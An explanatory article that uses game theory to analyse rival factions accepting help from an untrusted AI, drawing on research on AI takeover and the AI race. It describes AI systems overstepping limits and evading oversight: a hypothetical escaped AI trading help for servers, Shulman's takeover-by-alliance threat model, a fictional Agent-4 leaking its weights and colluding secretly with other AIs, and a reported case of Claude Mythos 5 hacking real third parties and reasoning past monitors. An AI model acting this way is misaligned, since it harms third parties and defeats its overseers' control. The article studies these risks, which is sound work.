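# The mutual enlistment dilemma: rival factions, untrusted AI and pledges not to use it

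## What is the mutual enlistment dilemma?

The mutual enlistment dilemma is a strategic problem in which two rivals can each gain an advantage by accepting help from an AI that both have reason to distrust. Each fears that the other will accept first, so both may take the help, although both would be safer if neither did.

In a hypothetical case, a ceasefire between a government and a breakaway province is failing. An AI that has escaped its developer's control, and runs on servers that neither side has located, writes to both commands. It offers the government the positions of the province's missile launchers, and offers the province a way into the government's telephone network and better guidance for its drones. As a sample, it sends each side one intercepted order, which turns out to be genuine. In return, it wants a guarded building, electricity and a promise that nobody will ask what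 its machines are computing. Officers on both sides suspect that the AI has plans of its own and that the other command has received a similar letter.

A faction here is any organised human side in a contest, such as a state, a party to a civil war, a political movement or a company. An AI is untrusted if its users have reason to suspect that it pursues aims of its own and they cannot rule this out. An AI is misaligned if it does pursue such aims, and its developers and users did not intend them and would reject them. An untrusted AI may turn out to be harmless, because "untrusted" describes what people know about it. A faction enlists an untrusted AI when it accepts the AI's help against a rival, and abstains when it refuses that help. The AI need not have escaped its developer's control. A company that uses its own poorly understood model to try to beat a competitor has also enlisted it.

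### The payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, reduces the officers' problem to four outcomes. The table shows them from one faction's point of view, labelled with the traditional letters for temptation, reward, punishment and the "sucker's payoff".

| | Rival abstains | Rival enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **Faction abstains** | R: neither side has the AI's help | S: only the rival has it |
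| **Faction enlists** | T: only this faction has it | P: both sides have it |

Suppose each command ranks the outcomes T, R, P and S from best to worst, with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the province abstains, the government gets 4 by enlisting and 3 by abstaining. If the province enlists, the government gets 2 by enlisting and 1 by abstaining. Enlisting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best move whatever the other side does. The same is true for the province, so both enlist and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had abstained. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. A game with this ranking is called a prisoner's dilemma.

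Now suppose that the officers are more afraid of what the AI might do with its guarded building. They would rather see nobody enlist than be the only side to do so, and the ranking becomes R, T, P, S. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare. Neither move is dominant any more, because each side does best by matching the other. Both sides abstaining is an equilibrium, and so is both enlisting, so the officers' choice depends on how likely they think the rival is to abstain. Let *p* be that probability, and let R, T, P and S be worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Abstaining then yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and enlisting yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so abstaining is better when *p* is above one half.

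In the assurance game, a mutual pledge to abstain works as long as each side believes the other will keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side does better by cheating even if it fully believes its rival will abstain, so the pledge needs penalties or some other support. Which game the factions are in depends partly on *q*, the probability that an enlisted AI turns on everyone.

Most formal work on rivalry over AI is about races to build it, in which competitors give up safety for speed. Applying its results to enlistment is an inference. One difference is that a company in a race chooses how careful to be with a product, while a faction that enlists an AI is dealing with something that may itself choose what to offer, to whom and when. The table does not include those choices by the AI.

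### Why a misaligned AI would offer its help

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, described the bargain from the AI's side in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He began by arguing that an AI that has subverted the software meant to supervise it may have vast intellectual resources but is still physically vulnerable, because people can destroy the buildings that house it. It remains vulnerable until it controls human society or has infrastructure that runs without humans. Governments have the land, labour and armies it lacks.

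Shulman therefore expected such an AI to trade. If the United States and its allies were ahead, it could approach countries that were behind or out of favour (he named North Korea, Russia and China) and offer them technology and the power to catch up in exchange for server farms and workers to build robots. He granted that these governments would have trouble trusting the AI, but thought it could partly overcome this by providing things with immediate, easily verified benefits. It could also point out that, if a government declined, the leading powers would press on anyway and somebody else might accept. The AI would then be using the dilemma to persuade, since a government that distrusts it completely can still accept the offer for fear that another government will.

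Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China and Russia would refuse. Shulman was less sure. He said the AI could argue that it never elected the officials in charge of it, that it had no intrinsic quarrel with humanity, and that it would give up little by treating its partners well. These claims are not absurd, and they would be hard to check. The AI could also make threats. If it could design a deadly pathogen, it could spread it and keep the remedy for those who submitted, or it could threaten individual leaders. Shulman did not think persuasion was certain to work, but he worried about its combination with threats. He also worried that the AI might need only a few allies, since it could greatly improve their weapons and intelligence.

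Shulman thought the major powers obviously share an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every government, and that the sensible course was to give one another credible assurances. Distrust makes this difficult. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back from building machines that might one day overthrow it, but once rivals catch up, he expected the kind of negative-sum thinking that has led to wars before. He didn't expect AI to help check what rivals were doing, because in this scenario the AIs that would do the checking already work against their owners. He called the great powers' position a "foolish prisoner's dilemma", though he was talking about the race to deploy AI rather than enlistment. In his account, the sides that enlist the AI are the ones that are behind. The table gives both factions the same payoffs, but a side that expects to lose anyway has less to lose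 by enlisting the AI, and a pledge has to bind that side too.

Shulman used the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had already built a longer argument on it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. He lost Spaniards along the way but gained allies who resented Aztec rule, including the city of Tlaxcala. At the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru with 168 soldiers in 1532, during an Inca civil war. He took the emperor hostage, later murdered him, and captured Cuzco in alliance with some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, also exploited local conflicts, though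 neither plague nor civil war played a part in his case.

From these cases Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer large territories even if its technology and diplomatic skill are only somewhat better than its opponents'. In the AI version, humans with AI advisers win a war against humans without them, then find that the advisers have become the rulers. He cautioned that he was not a historian, had not investigated the cases in detail, and thought they were suggestive but proved nothing about AI. When critics pointed to the role of disease, he narrowed the conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories.

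Forum commenters raised other objections when discussing a later talk by Kokotajlo, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. One of them, who cited the history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argued that the native peoples were hostile to one another and looked for allies themselves, especially against whichever local power was strongest. The Spaniards also left native power structures mostly intact in the first years, ruled through local elites, took over existing systems of tribute, and needed a very long time to establish direct control. Tlaxcala enjoyed a favoured status after the conquest.

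These points weaken the picture of a cunning outsider manipulating passive locals. They make the precedent fit the enlistment dilemma better, because they suggest that the factions themselves wanted help. They also cast doubt on how bad the alliance was for the locals. Kokotajlo stresses that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and subjected their allies, but in the commenters' account Tlaxcala benefited from its choice, at least for a time. A faction that looks only a few years ahead might study the same history and decide to enlist. The analogy also fails in one important respect, because Cortés could march with only one coalition, whereas copies of a single AI could serve both armies at once.

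The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, explored that possibility in a 2026 fictional scenario. Agent-4, a misaligned AI from an American company, faces shutdown on the president's orders. It leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), so that any government with enough computers can run it, and then writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely but argues that they should trust the United States less. It promises that they can watch everything it does and shut it down at any time, and it warns that countries that refuse will fall behind those that accept.

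In response, Washington threatens sanctions and offers countries a share in 15 per cent of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their data centres for traces of Agent-4. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks, as war looms, many of its hosts have put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Meanwhile, Agent-4 secretly cooperates with Deep-2, the AI China relies on. The two eventually approach Elara-3, the American government's AI, and all three agree to divide the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the terms to the White House, but the other two tell their hosts only about the arms-control treaty that comes with the deal.

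The scenario is evidence of what its writers find plausible, and Kokotajlo helped choose its events, so it does not independently support his historical argument. It does show that P may be far worse than either faction supposes. If the AIs on opposite sides are working together, both factions have armed the same third party. This is easy to miss in the payoff table, where P looks like the end of an ordinary arms race, with two sides holding matching weapons.

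### How far people can vouch for the AI they already use

Nobody has reported an offer like the one in the letter, but the uncertainty behind the word "untrusted" already exists. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real third parties during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

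Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its investigators then edited the evidence in front of the model and re-ran it from points in the record. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Monitoring the model's reasoning afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning convinced the monitor too. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful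 action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent.

The problem also arose outside that faulty setup, in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

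In the four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A general would still have little reason to trust an AI that reasons its way past signs of harm, because a conflict would give it both a task and an excuse to ignore those signs.

Developers' broader assurances are not firm either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, but acknowledges that they might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua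 and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

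That reasoning applies poorly in a conflict, because factions want help from capable AIs, and the reasoning is least reassuring for the most capable models. Better tests might one day provide another source of reassurance. But Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI might work against human control as it grows more powerful, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks show anything more than training to the test.

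### The case for striking a bargain

Some researchers who take misalignment very seriously still want people to make deals with AIs that may be misaligned. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI company whose model secretly has aims of its own and sabotages safety work when it can, but has less than a one per cent chance of ever gaining significant control of the future. The model should expect more capable successors to replace it, and they may not share its aims, so it has little to lose by dealing with humans. The company would offer a donation to a foundation charged with furthering the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage, report the security holes it knows of and help to make later models safe, all of which the company would forgo if it refused any contact with the AI.

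Redwood Research sees commitment as the main obstacle to a deal between humans and an AI. Its proposal draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational parties go to war, and attributes failed bargains to private information, indivisible stakes and, above all, promises that neither side can make binding. An AI may doubt that humans will ever pay, and humans cannot be sure that the AI will not attempt a takeover later. The proposal suggests remedies including legal trustees, immediate payment where the AI's help is easy to verify, and holding most of the money until better tools can establish whether the AI kept its word. A share in a future that humans control would give the AI a reason to keep its word.

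If the argument is right, a blanket rule against bargaining with untrusted AIs would have a downside, and a pledge between rivals should let a developer reward its own model for confessing. The argument gives much less support to the officers in the opening case, who want an advantage over an enemy this week, before anyone could inspect the AI's motives. They would offer the AI a protected building and electricity, which would strengthen it immediately, whereas Redwood's developer would hold back most of the reward. Redwood Research itself warns that a powerful AI with large ambitions may ignore an offer and try to take over, and that human promises would be less credible in a tense future with several competing developers.

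## Does the danger from the AI itself change the game?

The officers in the ceasefire case face two dangers: defeat by the other side, and an AI that turns on them both. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the second danger is small and in an assurance game if it is large enough. The threshold depends on how likely the AI is to turn on them (*q*) and how bad that catastrophe would be compared with the prize.

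### Where the game changes

A philosophy teacher worked out the line in an August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post is about two powers racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but its payoffs fit enlistment fairly well. Winning with an AI that stays loyal is worth W. Losing to a rival with a loyal AI is worth −W, because the winner's gains are taken from the loser. A catastrophe is worth D, a large negative number, to both sides. If neither side acts, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both act, each has an even chance of winning, so gains and losses from the contest cancel out on average and only the danger from the AI remains.

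Let W be 1 and D be −9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. The table gives the payoffs to one faction at two values of *q*.

| | Formula | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T**: enlists alone | (1 − *q*)W + *q*D | 0.5 | −1 |
| **R**: both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P**: both enlist | *q*D | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **S**: abstains alone | −(1 − *q*)W + *q*D | −1.4 | −2.6 |

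At *q* = 0.05 the ranking is T, R, P, S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and at *q* = 0.2 it is R, T, P, S, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes where enlisting alone is worth as much as mutual abstention, so that (1 − *q*)W + *q*D = 0. Solving for *q* gives the threshold *q*\* = W/(W − D), which is 0.1 here. The threshold would be 0.5 if catastrophe were only as bad as victory is good, and 0.01 if it were 99 times as bad.

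P is higher than S by (1 − *q*)W, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. In this model, then, a side that knows its rival has enlisted does better by enlisting too, even if the danger is great enough to remove the temptation to enlist first.

The post's author thinks the people who matter already accept a high enough *q*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the figure is "not zero". With D at −9, though, 10 per cent is right on the threshold, so these statements are enough only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is much worse than −9. They are also about AI in general, and people have reason to give a higher estimate for an AI that has escaped its developer and is bargaining with both sides in a war.

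The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, or on who is likelier to win if both sides act, because neither affects T or R. It does depend on setting mutual abstention at 0 for both, which suits two powers at peace better than a province that is losing a war. Suppose the government will probably win without any AI, so mutual abstention is worth 0.6 to the government and −0.6 to the province, and that the balance between them stays the same if both enlist. The province then gains by enlisting alone whenever *q* is below 0.16, and the government only when it is below 0.04. At *q* = 0.1 the province enlists whatever the government does. The government would like both to abstain but won't abstain alone, so it enlists too. The province ends up with −1.44 instead of the −0.6 it would have had if both had abstained, and the government with −0.36 instead of 0.6.

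So one side can be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in an assurance game, and the desperate side decides the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In another unequal case, found in that model, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and has a high chance of winning pauses while its rival races. When the two states are nearly level, the model tends towards preemption, the paper's term for a situation in which racing is the only stable outcome. This holds even if both states acknowledge that racing will probably end in ruin, because the other's first-mover advantage weighs on each of them more than that risk.

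### When a second AI adds to the danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence defeats any later one or prevents it from arising. This is a strong assumption even for superintelligence, and a stronger one for two armies that each have an AI in their command posts. The post's author conceded in the discussion below it that if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, abstaining may become the best move outright at all the higher values of *q*.

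The post gives no figures for this case, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each enlisted AI has an independent probability *q* of causing a catastrophe. If both sides enlist, catastrophe is avoided only if both AIs are harmless, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)². At *q* = 0.2 that is 0.36, and P falls from −1.8 to −3.24, while S stays at −2.6. A side that learns its rival has enlisted an AI now does better to abstain, and probably lose, than to enlist a second AI that might cause a catastrophe.

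If the rival has enlisted, the gain from enlisting too is (1 − *q*)(W + *q*D), which is negative when *q* is above W/(−D), or 1/9 with these numbers. Below 0.1 the factions are in a prisoner's dilemma, as before. Between 0.1 and about 0.111 they are in an assurance game, and above that abstaining is a dominant strategy. The assurance range is narrow because the first and second sides to enlist now face almost the same gamble. The second has slightly more reason to take it because it already faces defeat, so a catastrophe would be a slightly smaller loss for it.

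*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, finds a similar contrast with a simpler model. In October 2026 Conitzer had attended an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Some people there described the decision to start this process as a prisoner's dilemma, and others objected. In the model, each of two players can press a button to start it. Pressing the button gives only that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r* to both. Because *r* measures damage relative to the benefit, it can be greater than 1. The table gives the results in terms of T, R, P and S.

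| | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, risks add up | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Both press, and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4, risks add up | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add up | −1/2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 | Abstaining is dominant |
| *r* = 3/2, risks do not add up | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Assurance game |

When the risks add up, two processes do twice the expected damage of one, and no value of *r* produces an assurance game. At *r* = 1 the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which pressing is the worse choice whatever the other player does. The last row describes the opposite extreme, in which such processes either always end in disaster or never do, so running two is no more dangerous than running one. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between.

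For the last row, Conitzer prefers a different story from the stag hunt. Two people who like candles rent the halves of a duplex that may have been built with extremely flammable materials. If it was, and either tenant lights a candle, the whole house burns down. Neither would light one if living there alone, yet it can be an equilibrium for both to do so, because a tenant whose neighbour is already burning candles gains nothing by not lighting any. Conitzer calls this situation crazy and asks how anybody would get into it, when the natural starting point is not to light candles. The best explanation on offer is that both tenants were in the habit of burning tiny, harmless candles, and then one day the shops had only large ones. Armies that already use weaker AI for maps, translation and targeting could come to enlist a dangerous one in the same way, without any officer ever considering it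 as a new decision.

The house example nearly fits two factions that enlist copies of the same AI. Whether the AI has hostile aims is a single fact about it, so if the government's copy is dangerous, the province's is too. The province's officers may reason that abstaining won't prevent a catastrophe, but it could make one less likely, because an AI that means to turn on people has a better chance with a foothold in two armies than in one. Suppose the probability of catastrophe, *q*, is 0.2 with a single host, and W and D are as before. If a second host raises that probability above roughly 0.29, the second faction does better to abstain. If the increase is smaller, the assurance game remains. The officers would therefore need to know how much the AI would gain from their help in particular, which is a different question from whether it is trustworthy.

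Collusion makes matters worse and can produce a third kind of game. Suppose two different AIs are each fairly safe alone, with a probability of catastrophe of 0.05, but are much more dangerous if they cooperate, so that enlisting both raises it to 0.2. T is then 0.5 and S is −1.4, as in the table's first column, but P is −1.8. Each faction wants to be the only one to enlist an AI, but if the other has already done so, it would rather accept probable defeat than enlist the second. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The side that commits itself first and lets the other know has the advantage, but if each side expects the other to give way, the result is disaster.

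The factions would have to know about the collusion to see that they were in this game. Officers who believed the two AIs were rivals, as most of the hosts do in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would estimate P at −0.45 when it was really −1.8. They would enlist, believing they were only matching the enemy.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference to whether anyone holds back.

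In Tan's model, two sides can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Let V be its value to the winner, I the cost of the investment, C the damage a catastrophe does to each side, and *q* the probability of a catastrophe. In a winner-take-all race, the first side to deploy can expect (1 − *q*)V − *q*C − I. The other side can expect −*q*C, because it wins nothing but would suffer the same catastrophe. Since *q*C appears in both payoffs, it cancels out, and going first is better whenever V exceeds I/(1 − *q*), however large C is.

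However, going first has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + *q*C)/(1 − *q*). Between the two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to lose. With I at 1, *q* at 0.2 and C at 9, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.5. If C rises to 99, it runs from 1.25 to 26. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which both sides deploy at an expected loss. Tan concludes that "warning shots", accidents bad enough to alarm everyone but not to destroy them, would not stop the race unless they led to changes in the payoffs.

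This seems to contradict the model in the August post, but the two share the same arithmetic. In the *q* model, too, a side that assumes its rival will enlist compares P with S, finds *q*D in both, and enlists. The difference is that Tan's model has no outcome in which both sides hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the players choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint. Tan discusses that paper and says plainly that Tan's own model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. The suicide region is a good description of factions that have already given up on each other, but it can't show that they had to.

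The cancellation also requires that the catastrophe be equally likely whichever side acts, and no more likely if both do. Tan therefore contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire may escape the damage altogether, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. If each enlisted AI adds its own danger, a side can likewise avoid part of the damage by not enlisting one, and the size of the damage matters again.

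Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice C to eliminate the suicide region, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would help. The other is an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, with C at 9, the winner would have to promise the loser about 39 per cent. Companies might sign a contract like that, but a government at war seems unlikely to promise rebels two-fifths of its victory, and the rebels seem even less likely to believe it.

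### Is breakout too tempting?

The best-known case against any agreement predates these models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. In his view, either party to the treaty could too easily attempt "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, and too easily fear that the other was about to. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, when it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

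Hunter Ash, in a 2026 social media post that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, added that the losing side could not retaliate. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear superintelligence most think that building it is the same as using it, so a country that keeps its promise has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

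The philosophy teacher replied with two nuclear games. In the first, two countries decide whether to build a bomb. Building costs 1, and a country that is alone in having the bomb can take 2 from the other. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −1 and −2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, both countries have arsenals that can survive an attack, and they decide whether to strike. A country that strikes alone suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the country it hits gets −5. Both get −4 if both strike and 0 if neither does. This is an assurance game because retaliation makes a lone attack worse than peace. A dangerous AI can make enlisting it alone worse than mutual restraint even without retaliation, because the side that enlists it may be its victim. The 50 per cent figure follows from the formula only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good, and few people would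 say that of losing control of the future to a machine.

This answers Ash on what kind of game it is, but part of the worry remains. How bad it is to lose does not change *q*\*, but it does affect how sure each side must be of the other before it abstains. Aschenbrenner's argument is also stronger if read as a claim about W. If superintelligence brings lasting supremacy, W might be 9 instead of 1, and with D at −9 the threshold rises to 0.5. But Aschenbrenner also writes that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety, with both sides hurrying through the most dangerous stage. That means *q* is high in the same race that he thinks the parties could not resist. This is the central argument of Katzke and Futerman (2025). They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival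 first, also imply that the race risks war between great powers and loss of control of the AI. They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game.

The temptation to break out also depends on how quickly the other side notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a model in which keeping an agreement is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and winning the race might be worth 2. The cheat's chance of winning may be close to one half if the other side detects the breach quickly, and much higher if it does not. Suppose that losing is also worth 0 and that *q* is the chance of catastrophe. A cheat with an even chance of winning can then expect 1 − *q*, which is less than 1 if there is any danger at all. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 1.8(1 − *q*), so cheating is better than keeping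 the agreement unless *q* is above about 0.44.

Enlisting an AI differs here from building one, mostly in a way that weakens Ash's point. A country that has stopped its research cannot produce a superintelligence in a week, but a province that learns that the government has accepted the AI's offer can accept its own the same evening, if the offer is still open. The advantage of going first may therefore be brief. The AI also controls that advantage, and an AI that wants two hosts has no reason to let either of them win quickly, so a government that enlists it hoping for T may end up with P.

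Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the assurance game by a different route. They start with the payoffs they believe supporters of racing assume (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and change three of them in turn. First they lower P to 1, because a race raises several largely independent risks: takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Next they lower T to 3, because coming first may not bring domination. A rival slightly behind may still resist, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres, and very fast progress makes it more likely that nobody stays in control. T now equals R, and racing is no longer dominant. Finally, they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which gives an assurance game.

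They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size, but even the order is open to argument. The last step makes restraint strictly better than racing alone, but enemies in the middle of a war have less to gain from working together than the United States and China do. The first step, on the other hand, is too small. A side that races alone also runs many of the risks on the list, so T should fall along with P. In the *q* model, the fall in T is enough to change the game without any bonus for cooperation.

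Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, which is the case Tan treats as normal. They argue that no such certainty exists, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. In 2025 they also argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing modest government spending and openly published models. That evidence is becoming outdated, since by November 2026 Conitzer was describing companies that had started to pursue self-improving AI.

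In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the fact that people are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing hard, but if the only prizes are for checkers, it isn't really a chess tournament. Grace also compares the race to several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This comparison fits enlistment even better than it fits the race to build AI, because a developer at least builds its own AI, whereas the officers in the ceasefire case found one they had not built.

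### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far both factions have shared the same estimate of *q*. Suppose instead that the government puts it at 0.05 and the province at 0.2, with the original payoffs. Enlisting is then dominant for the government. The province would abstain if the government did, but if it knows the government's estimate, it expects to be abstaining alone, so it enlists too, for a payoff of −1.8 rather than −2.6. Each is then worse off, by its own estimate, than if neither had enlisted. A pledge to abstain therefore holds only if the lower of the two estimates is high enough.

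If each AI is an independent danger, the same disagreement ends differently. The province, which puts the danger at 0.2, abstains even if the government enlists an AI, so the government can enlist one without expecting a response. The more frightened side loses the contest, and its caution makes enlisting an AI more attractive to the other side despite the risk.

In both cases the province has a strong interest in raising the government's estimate of the danger. An increase from 0.05 to just over 0.1 is enough to make the government willing to abstain if the province does. The obvious way to raise the estimate is to share any evidence the province has about the AI. But the government will wonder why an enemy is so anxious for it to turn down a powerful ally, so evidence that its own experts can check will count for much more than warnings.

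The sides may also disagree about who can handle the AI. If a side believes that a catastrophe is less likely if it deploys the AI than if its rival does, C no longer cancels. The difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by C, becomes an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose that each side puts the risk at 0.1 if it deploys and 0.3 if the other does. With C at 9, the premium is 1.8, which is more than the investment of 1, so each side would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with C, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest motive to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Two rival generals could easily think the same way, each trusting his own side's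 safeguards more than the other's.

Even a leader who estimates *q* accurately will hold back only as far as they care about the catastrophe. Suppose the true values are *q* = 0.2 and D = −9, but the leader counts only a third of the damage. D is then effectively −3, which raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 and T from −1 to 0.2. Because *q* is now below the threshold, the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

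Companies have a commercial reason to discount in this way. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI systems take on work faster than people can check it, it becomes rational for each firm to use unchecked systems, because the firm keeps the profits while everyone bears the risk to the whole system. Even a state that counts all the damage to itself leaves out the damage to its enemy. In Tan's model, this is why a side that ignores the race and waits until it expects to gain still deploys earlier than is best for the two sides together.

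Leaders also have private stakes. A commenter on the August post pointed out that the rapid arrival of superintelligence might decide whether an ageing person dies or lives more or less indefinitely, which makes the prize larger for that person than for the country. The author doubted that many people in government think this way yet. Defeat is a more familiar private stake. A ruler who is losing a war, and who expects to die if it is lost, may see little difference between defeat and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even a very high *q* gives that ruler no reason to abstain, since enlisting the AI offers the only chance of survival. A guarantee of safe exile might do more to prevent the ruler from enlisting it than any evidence about the AI.

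## Can fear alone push both sides to enlist?

Suppose neither side is desperate, and both commands in the ceasefire case think the AI is dangerous enough to put them in an assurance game. Each would abstain if it were sure the other would too. Neither can be sure, and that doubt alone may be enough to make both enlist the AI.

### The tipping belief

Let *e* be the probability, in one faction's judgement, that its rival will enlist. Abstaining is then worth (1 − *e*)R + *e*S on average, and enlisting is worth (1 − *e*)T + *e*P. Enlisting is better once *e*(P − S) exceeds (1 − *e*)(R − T), which means once

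*e* > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The value on the right is the faction's tipping belief. The faction loses R − T by enlisting when the rival abstains, and P − S by abstaining when the rival enlists. The table gives the results for the *q* model, with W at 1 and D at −9 as before.

| *q* | R − T | P − S | Tipping belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 (5/9) |
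| 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

All four rows are assurance games, but they require very different amounts of confidence that the rival will hold back. At *q* = 0.2, a faction can hold back even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to enlist. At *q* = 0.12, a one-in-five chance that the rival will enlist is enough to make it enlist too. Evidence that moves both sides from *q* = 0.12 to *q* = 0.2 therefore triples the level of suspicion at which they can still hold back.

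These figures assume that a second AI adds nothing to the danger. If it adds enough that each side does better by abstaining whatever the other does, fear of the rival gives neither side a reason to enlist.

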